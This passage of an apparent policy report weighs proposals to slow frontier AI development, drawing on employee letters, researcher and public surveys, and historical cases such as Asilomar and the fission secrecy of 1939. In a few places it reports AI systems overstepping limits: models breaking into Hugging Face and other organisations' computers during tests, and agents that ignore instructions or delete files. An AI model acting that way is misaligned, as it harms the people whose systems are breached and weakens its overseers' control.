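Suppose that 1,500 of Anthropic's 5,567 employees were researchers. If 200 of the 546 signers were researchers, 13% of the company's researchers signed; if 450 were, 30% did. The list does not show which figure is closer, because many signers gave only their employer's name and many others gave the title "member of technical staff", which covers both researchers and engineers.

People also had reasons other than disagreement for not signing. Some had probably not got round to it, since the count was still rising. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gave a count of 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 1,324 by 2 August. Others may have distrusted the US government or worried about their careers. Some may have found the letter too weak, as did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence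 Research Institute, who was outside the companies and called it "softpedaling". The people missing from the list could therefore include both engineers who wanted a total ban and engineers who wanted no limits at all.

The signers agreed on little beyond the request itself. In the comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected, one OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping", while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Jacob Coxon signed about six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. Mowshowitz admired the wording because people could support it without accepting any particular view of the danger. That helped attract signatures, but it also means they show only that more than a thousand employees wanted the option of slowing down.

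Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees who signed it were siding with management. The 62 Meta employees who signed were going against Mark Zuckerberg's public position. They were probably taking a bigger risk, and their signatures are better evidence of independent conviction than 62 more from Anthropic would have been. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, which had become part of Musk's SpaceXAI, was conspicuously missing.

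Mowshowitz also thought that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Anthropic were all on the list, so the letter is strong evidence that concern is common among the most senior researchers, but weak evidence about everyone else. It did not come from a professional society that could claim to represent its members. According to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter.

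### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey has a major advantage over a petition because people can answer no. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it contacted. It asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry about competitors getting ahead.

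AI researchers are split on how fast the field should progress. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that about 35% preferred slower progress and 27% the current pace, which leaves slightly more than a third who preferred faster progress. Three times as many wanted "much faster" progress (15.6%) as wanted "much slower" progress.

The same survey led to headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* set out objections to this figure. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, pointed out that AI Impacts had not recruited from conferences on AI ethics, whose participants might have had other priorities. People who already worry about extinction may also be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about the future of AI.

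O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticised the survey for a different reason. They thought asking researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" treated them as forecasters and left no room for other worries. Their own survey, run from University College London (UCL) in June and July 2024, was larger. They emailed 99,516 randomly selected people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the replies they analysed came from about 4% of those invited.

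When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", respondents most often named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, and 1.6% named the speed of development. Others named alignment and control, advanced AI, safety in general or human disempowerment. If these answers are counted with existential risk, at most 12% of respondents shared something like the leaders' fears.

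In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answered "our survey suggests not". The survey doesn't quite show this, because it asked for only one worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still name misinformation, which is happening already. The two surveys are therefore compatible, since many researchers may think a catastrophe is possible without thinking of it first when asked what worries them.

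The UCL team also asked whether "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that about four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed. A plurality therefore opposed maximum speed, but they may still be content with the present speed. Researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to want it quickly.

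The respondents agreed much more about training data. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted companies either to get permission or to let creators opt out. Similar shares of academic researchers (47%) and industry researchers (43%) wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creator. A professional council elected by AI researchers might agree more easily on a rule about copyright than on one about pace.

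All these answers predate the events that alarmed the leaders in 2026. AI Impacts asked its questions before AI agents could do much useful work, and the UCL survey closed two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down within a few months, and other researchers may have done the same.

The surveys also reached few of the people whom a frontier speed limit would affect most. In the UCL sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The newer study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risk, but only 9 of the 227 who gave their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company. There is a petition for staff at those companies, but it has no "no" option, and the surveys of the wider field are going out of date. An anonymous poll of research staff at the frontier companies would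 be more informative than another open letter.

### Whom researchers want in charge

Whether researchers agree with the leaders about the danger is separate from whether they trust them to deal with it. The available evidence suggests that researchers outside the companies are wary of the companies. A majority of the UCL respondents thought that the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. The Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* found that AI experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. O'Donovan and colleagues note that Pew's 1,013 experts also shared the public's wish for more regulation.

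Researchers had similar preferences before the current alarm. In 2019, 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, about 17% of those invited, rated how much they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest. They trusted international and scientific organisations most. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries. These results give more support to a professional body for AI than to chief executives acting as one.

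Researchers seem willing to accept responsibility. Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for the systems' effects. But the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning more in decisions about how to use AI than about what to develop. They also disagreed with the public about who should be responsible for using AI safely. A profession with these attitudes might well try to govern itself, but it could expect the public to dispute how much it should decide alone.

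### Researchers who think the leaders have the wrong priorities

One UCL respondent did not fear a rogue superintelligence but worried about people deploying much "stupider" AI for their own benefit. Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned harmful, mistaken or excessive use of AI. Limiting the next generation of models does little to address these worries. A slowdown in training would not stop anyone from using an existing model for fraud, or make an employer check whether a hiring system discriminates. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to spend less time speculating about future risks and more on harms that already concern the public.

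These researchers could support a slowdown. Fewer new models would give courts, schools and employers time to adapt to existing ones, and outside testers can check for bias as well as for the ability to write malware. But they would probably write different rules from Amodei's. A code that dealt only with recursive self-improvement would leave out most of what they consider dangerous.

Others think that the leaders exaggerate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since a person can think that a danger deserves serious work and that other people talk about it too much.

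The same survey helps explain why public warnings can sound more unanimous than the field is. Respondents rated the statement that the risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. Safety researchers study these dangers full-time, so their opinion deserves weight, but people who already feared AI are also more likely to choose the job. If a code relied on safety researchers alone, most other researchers would be asked to enforce rules against a danger that many of them doubt.

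### Zuckerberg and Huang

Zuckerberg answered Amodei's essay three days later, on 15 September. He did not deny that AI could be dangerous. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports his view that every laboratory has the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at a pace that lets it train models safely. He also said companies face "significant liability" for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months for safety and security reasons: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

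Zuckerberg argues that customers give companies an incentive to fix misaligned agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes him as saying that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". He is right about many faults. An agent that ignores instructions or deletes its owner's files will lose customers, and its maker will want to fix it without prompting from a regulator.

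Customers are less likely to punish a company for harm to other people. For example, OpenAI's paying users had no bad experience from the break-in at Hugging Face that would have driven them to a competitor. Market pressure is least effective on internal research, where the leaders see the greatest danger.

Zuckerberg's position is still closer to Amodei's than the headlines suggested. He too argued against racing towards recursive self-improvement, and said that committing most computing power to serving people was one of the best ways to develop AI safely. He wants each company to make that choice for itself, which is the most individual form of self-governance. The Muse delay shows that a company can sometimes act alone, but it concerned one product launch, not the pace of the company's research.

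Jensen Huang spoke at the same Salesforce conference as Amodei that day. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which much of the industry trains its models, and it would lose sales if its customers slowed down. Huang said that companies should pause to fix a product if they notice it is unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws or an industry-wide slowdown, and called the choice between speed and safety a false one. His argument is sound for defects that a company can find and fix before they hurt anyone, but it assumes that the company will notice them in time, which Pachocki's warning about monitoring gives reason to doubt.

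Amodei gave a different reason for thinking that a slower pace would be acceptable. He told the conference that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. If so, customers would have plenty to gain from existing models for years.

### The open-weights letter

Four days before the employees' letter, a group of companies led by Microsoft published one with a very different emphasis, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July. According to Willison, its 235 signers included Nvidia, Amazon, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the Linux Foundation, with OpenAI joining later. Anyone can download, run and modify the learned numbers of an open-weight model. Willison read the letter as an attempt to dissuade the US government from restricting such models in the name of safety.

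The signers gave safety reasons of their own. They argued that criminals can steal or misuse closed models, and that outsiders cannot detect some of these models' failures. In their view, if a few companies control all the best models, each company is a single point of failure, whereas public weights allow many researchers to look for vulnerabilities and build safeguards. The signers also defended distillation, in which developers use one model's outputs to help train another.

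Many researchers would accept this serious argument against leaving safety to a handful of companies. In the UCL survey, most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, though the question did not define the term. But open weights make pacing harder. A company can withdraw a closed model when it discovers a fault, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Developers outside an agreement can also catch up through distillation, by training their own models on the outputs of models from developers inside it.

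Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better models than America's, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The company said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. OpenAI supported both letters. Its position is consistent as long as pacing remains an option for later, but if governments tried to enforce a limit, OpenAI would have to say which open models the limit should cover.

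### Public opinion

Amodei and his supporters can claim more agreement from the American public than anyone has shown among AI researchers. In a poll published in October 2026 by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, most adults said that AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the full result, which appears in the table beside the two surveys of researchers.

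| Who answered, and when | What they had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | The rate of progress that would make them most optimistic | About 35% slower, 27% current, the rest faster |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible | About 40% no, 29% yes |
| US adults, 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

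The gap between 35% and 64% is too large to ignore, but the polls used different wording and were taken three eventful years apart, so researchers might answer differently today. The public may also have other reasons for wanting AI to slow down. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. Officials who claim that America cannot slow down because China won't may be right about the danger, but most of their voters rank other goals higher.

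Public support does not give company heads authority over their profession, since voters cannot make a researcher follow a code. That support is much more useful to a government, because a law limiting the pace of AI needs public consent, and legislators can pass it even if researchers remain divided.

The British public seems to prefer that route. The Alan Turing Institute (2023) found that 62% of people in Britain would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations guided its use. When asked who should be responsible for ensuring AI is used safely, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer. After reports in 2026 that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, YouGov asked Britons what rules should be in place to prevent this. Respondents could choose several measures. Companies' legal liability for damage was chosen by 64%, stricter government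 regulation of testing by 61%, and independent audits before deployment by 42%. Only 24% chose industry self-regulation and voluntary codes.

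## When scientists have restrained their own work

Few of the Britons in that poll chose voluntary codes, but scientists have sometimes held back their own work when no law required it. American physicists censored themselves before their government asked them to, and biologists stopped experiments they thought might be dangerous. Other attempts failed because one researcher would not cooperate. Comparing these cases helps explain when the leaders of a field can get its members to wait.

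### Physicists and the secret of fission

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and release energy. If each split also freed enough new neutrons, those neutrons would split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that such a reaction could power a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

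*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, uses letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!" In March, experiments at Columbia showed that fission releases neutrons, and German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

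Szilard's friends soon won over leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the journal's editor. Under their plan, researchers would still send papers to journals, which would certify who made a discovery first but delay printing. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately.

They still needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published the finding that fission frees neutrons. The next result, the number of neutrons per fission, would help show whether a chain reaction was possible. In early April Joliot replied that he would publish it. He disliked secrecy, thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that every rival would keep to an unprecedented pact. His team also needed to be first with its discoveries to attract money for nuclear power. As far as the French knew, only two refugees loosely attached to Columbia were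 behind the request, and Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Niels Bohr.

The plan collapsed after less than a month. The French result appeared on 22 April and prompted scientists in Germany to alert their government to uranium, and a British physicist to do the same in London.

Szilard tried again in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. The US government left the matter to the scientists. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that they impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. Fermi's group had just found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly kept the figure secret. German scientists later measured it wrongly, gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed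 the course of the war.

In June 1940, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors as a member of a National Research Council committee, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by post and told the editors which ones to hold. The US government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and praises the scientists' "complete cooperation". The arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work, so the committee had little to review. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish the secret research.

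Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he had an official position and partly because the war had changed minds. He also worked with the journals, which nearly every important paper had to pass through. But the physicists restricted only publication. They continued the research, and several helped build the bomb. Their secrecy is a precedent for keeping AI discoveries from a rival country, but not for slowing down at home.

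### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Biologists went further in the 1970s by stopping some experiments. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine DNA from bacteria with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that a younger microbiologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step.

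New enzymes soon made it much easier to join DNA from different species, a technique that produces "recombinant" DNA. In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

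- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell

The eleven signers admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile research would have to wait or might never happen. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

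Nobody could punish a laboratory that ignored the letter, and many scientists protested. Even so, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. The request was easy to comply with because it covered a short list of experiments, only a handful of laboratories could do such work, and everyone knew when the scientists would meet to reconsider. Several signers were leaders in the technique, so they were giving up experiments of their own.

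The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 scientists met for three and a half days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, warned them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They nearly failed to agree. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, another organiser, immediately stood up and asked what had changed in six months.

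On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists how courts might hold them liable for accidents. One suggested that the US Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson thinks the prospect of government control made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with appropriate safeguards, agreeing that "the pause is over". Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the organisers' full statement.

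### How the risk levels worked

The Asilomar participants replaced the halt with precautions that increased with the danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk. Researchers were to judge an experiment's risk by where the DNA came from and what it might do in its new host, then take the precautions for that level.

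| Level of risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Also restricted access, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
| Moderate | DNA from primates or from many animal viruses | Also gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened host organisms |
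| High | Experiments that might create a severe danger to staff or the public | Also air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

Weakened hosts were the most original part of the scheme. Biologists would breed bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and similarly weakened viruses to carry DNA into them. Suppose a microbe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping the building and a one-in-a-million chance of surviving once outside. If the two barriers fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a billion. The participants believed such organisms could make the research many orders of magnitude safer.

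The participants ruled out copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of altered organisms that could make harmful products. They set provisional containment levels for all other experiments. They described their first estimates of risk as "difficult and intuitive" and planned to start with strict rules, then adjust them as they learned more.

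Today's AI companies also match protections to dangers in their safety frameworks, but each writes its own levels, while the biologists agreed on one scale for every laboratory.

### How research funding gave the rules force

The day after the conference, a new NIH committee adopted the scientists' statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. Full guidelines followed in June 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the guidelines were not law but that a federal agency could enforce them on the researchers it funded. Other agencies adopted the same rules for their own grants, and most companies complied voluntarily.

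Without that backing, the agreement might not have lasted. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements were already "losing their hold on the scientists" when he issued the guidelines, sixteen months after Asilomar. He had an interest in showing that his agency was needed, but he was also well placed to see compliance weaken.

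The scientists were much less keen on legislation. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills on DNA research in 1977 and 1978. Some would have required licences for researchers and laboratories, and one would have stopped the research until someone had assessed the risk. Scientists and their organisations lobbied against the bills, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A federal committee had concluded in 1977 that only a new law could extend the guidelines to all American research. Without one, the guidelines still did not bind private companies.

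The rules became looser as evidence accumulated. At a workshop in 1977, infection specialists helped show that *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, was unlikely to become an epidemic germ. About 80% of studies used this strain, and by July 1981 the NIH had exempted research with it from the guidelines. In April 1981 Baltimore and a colleague proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties, but in February 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

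Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had since carried out millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health. This doesn't show that the moratorium was a mistake, because nobody knew it in 1974 and seven months was a short time to wait in order to find out more.

### What the scientists left off the agenda

The organisers of the Asilomar conference limited the discussion to accidents. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the conference was about "the means, not the ends". The participants discussed how to handle altered bacteria safely, but not whether anyone should alter human genes or how governments might abuse the technique.

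The narrow agenda at Asilomar helped the scientists agree within a few days, but it left out some serious dangers. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, points out that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme. Members of the friendly Soviet delegation at the conference were involved in it.

Berg chose the participants for their expertise. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists were not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". Participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

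They also said little about money. In 1974 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who invented the main technique, applied for a patent on it. Both also signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Berg was horrified when he found out about the patent application a few weeks before Asilomar. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out then, people would have dismissed the scientists' self-regulation as a way to get rich. Critics of AI companies are similarly suspicious of warnings from people who own shares in those companies.

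The public soon demanded a say anyway. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard University's planned laboratory and suspended the riskier experiments. A panel of local residents studied the subject for several months and recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards. Their recommendation is evidence against the fear that laypeople would ban research they did not understand.

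In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Luis Campos, a historian and the anniversary meeting's lead organiser, described three competing memories of the original. Some people remember it as a model of ethical self-governance, some as a needless disruption of good research, and some as an elitist attempt to avoid regulation.

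Each way of remembering Asilomar has some support. The scientists did stop, the danger turned out to be much smaller than they had feared, and they hoped to keep control away from politicians. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) takes a fairly generous view, arguing that the scientists took on responsibility by discussing it in front of witnesses. Hurlbut (2025) is more critical in *Taking responsibility*, arguing that scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence in the short run but has ended up producing distrust.

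The scientists of 1975 could vote on a single question because they had kept so many people and subjects out. The organisers of the anniversary meeting invited more young researchers, social scientists, activists and people from poorer countries, which led to a broader debate but a less definite result. The meeting produced 27 "entreaties", non-binding requests that each needed the support of only about a tenth of those attending.

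### The influenza pause of 2012

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died. A US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the teams' papers.

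On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments and scientists discuss the rules. They later extended the pause, and in January 2013 they declared it over in countries that had decided how to handle such work. Researchers with American funding had to wait a little longer for the US government's new criteria.

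The pause had a limited effect because the altered viruses already existed. Both teams published their work in full during the pause, after the advisory board changed its mind. As in the 1970s, the research's funders had more power than those who signed the letter. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. The halt lasted more than three years and applied to grantees whether or not they agreed with it.

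### Heritable genome editing and He Jiankui

By 2015, a technique called CRISPR had made altering genes cheap and fairly easy. If a doctor edits an embryo's genes, the child can pass the changes on to later generations. In March 2015 Berg and Baltimore joined Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, and others in strongly discouraging anyone from trying this in patients. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to its use.

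Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several scientists abroad had known something of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none had alerted the public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

In March 2019, Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a firmer commitment, asking governments to forbid any clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. The proposed ban did not cover laboratory research. No global moratorium followed, although Cobb notes that clinical use is illegal in most countries and that summits as recent as 2023 have opposed it.

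Even near-total agreement among scientists may not be enough to restrain a technology that one reckless person can use. He Jiankui needed only a small team and some willing couples to create gene-edited babies, though nearly everyone else in his field was holding back. His colleagues could condemn him afterwards, but they had no power to imprison him, as a court later did.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

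An early case in AI came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that looks primitive now but could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped develop it. The company feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it released only a small version.

OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release lasted nine months and depended entirely on the company's decision. In August, two graduate students released their own copy of the full-sized model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, years before critics began to call such warnings "doom marketing".

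The delay gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions and test ways of detecting machine-written text. But OpenAI held back a finished model without slowing its research, and the delay could last only until someone else built an equivalent.

### Mirror-image bacteria

The most recent biological case concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet built. Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed or right-handed shape, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses the same versions almost everywhere. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite versions. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that 38 prominent researchers had warned that such bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants. Mirror bacteria were then probably at least a decade away.

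According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, some of the people behind the warning had received a three-million-dollar government grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay changed their minds and now argue that nobody should make them. Like the signers of the 1974 letter, they were giving up the same work they asked others to give up.

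At the Asilomar anniversary meeting, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Some of the campaigners wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist still pursuing mirror life as a long-term goal. Even so, they argued that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and asked governments to act.

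Governments and funders have moved more cautiously. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In October, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders.

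The United Nations' scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", according to BBC Science Focus. Laboratories have already made enzymes that can copy mirror-image genetic material. The restraint has held so far, but nobody can build mirror life yet, which makes it easy to promise not to.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on five conditions that seem likely to affect whether restraint lasts. The entries are rough judgements.

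| Case | Groups able to do the work | Commercial stakes | Control by funders | Ease of detecting a breach | Agreement on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939–40 | Few | Low, with hopes of nuclear power | Weak; journals mattered more | Easy once a paper appeared | Weak in 1939, strong by mid-1940 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Few | Low but rising | Strong | Moderate | Enough for a short pause |
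| H5N1, 2012 | Few | Low | Strong | Moderate | Divided |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Many | Moderate | Weak over private clinics | Hard before a birth | Strong on safety, weaker on ethics |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Few, but growing | Low | Weak | Easy once someone released a copy | Weak |
| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | None yet | Low | Potentially strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Few | Very high | Weak | Easy for releases, hard for internal work | Divided |

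Voluntary restraint can fail even when few groups are involved, as it did in 1939, when Joliot's refusal ended the plan to withhold fission results although hardly anyone else was doing the same experiments. It can also fail when scientists agree on the danger, as it did when He Jiankui created gene-edited babies. Biologists' restraint on recombinant DNA research outlasted their first enthusiasm because the NIH could attach rules to its grants. That suggests voluntary agreement works best as a temporary measure until more enforceable rules are in place.

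Six cases can't prove this. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and these cases cover only a few. The list also favors dramatic episodes, because those are the ones people remember. It probably misses many successes, since a researcher who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no record. It also leaves out dangerous work that nobody thought to question.

The cases are not independent either. Berg helped lead the 1974 moratorium and signed calls on genome editing more than forty years later, and the campaigners against mirror life gathered signatures at Asilomar. Later scientists may have copied the method of the 1975 Asilomar conference because it was famous, whether or not it suited their problem.

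### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Few companies are at the frontier, which should make an agreement easier to negotiate, but some of the companies that matter are Chinese. Szilard could not persuade a friendly scientist in Paris who was as alarmed by Hitler as he was, and American AI companies would need competitors in a rival country to cooperate.

The commercial stakes in AI are far higher than in any of the earlier cases. The biologists met when biotechnology was hardly an industry, and the worst embarrassment they risked was over a patent application. Anthropic's investors now have more than a trillion dollars at stake. Cobb concludes from Asilomar that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, and he cites AI as a debate that has come too late. He may be too pessimistic, since governments regulate many profitable industries, but his point is a good reason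 not to expect a repeat of 1974.

Frontier AI companies also have no equivalent of the NIH. They get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want faster progress. Nvidia could pressure many of them by withholding its chips, but its CEO, Jensen Huang, opposes an industry-wide slowdown.

Some broken promises would be easier to detect than others. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, and a very large data centre is hard to hide. They can't easily see how fast a company is improving its models in private. Employees would know, but several of He Jiankui's colleagues also knew about his plans, and inside knowledge helps only if people are willing and able to report it.

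The leaders of several AI companies agree that the danger is serious, but the wider field is divided. That division doesn't necessarily rule out a slowdown. Many biologists in 1974 thought the danger in their field was exaggerated, but they still waited, partly because the wait was short and their competitors were waiting too.

The biologists had another advantage that AI researchers lack. One of their main questions was whether a common laboratory bacterium could become dangerous outside the laboratory. Specialists largely answered it within a few years, and the answer covered most of the experiments in the field. AI researchers have no comparable test for whether a more capable model will stay under control, and they have to ask that question again for each new model.

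Some of the forbidden DNA experiments could have shown whether the danger was real. Amodei prefers slowing down to stopping for a similar reason, but a slowdown has no natural end. The biologists of 1974 knew they would meet early the next year to decide what to do, but the AI leaders have not yet set a date or agreed on what they would need to learn before speeding up again.

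## Licensing the people who build AI

Frontier AI companies depend on skilled people, so a government could discipline the companies by deciding who may do the work. It can't do so through research grants, as the NIH did with biologists. Under a licensing system, an engineer who skipped an essential safety test could lose their career, even if a manager had approved. Several lawyers and computer scientists have proposed occupational licences for AI engineers for this reason, and Texas has already tried licensing software engineers.

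### Certificates, registers and licences

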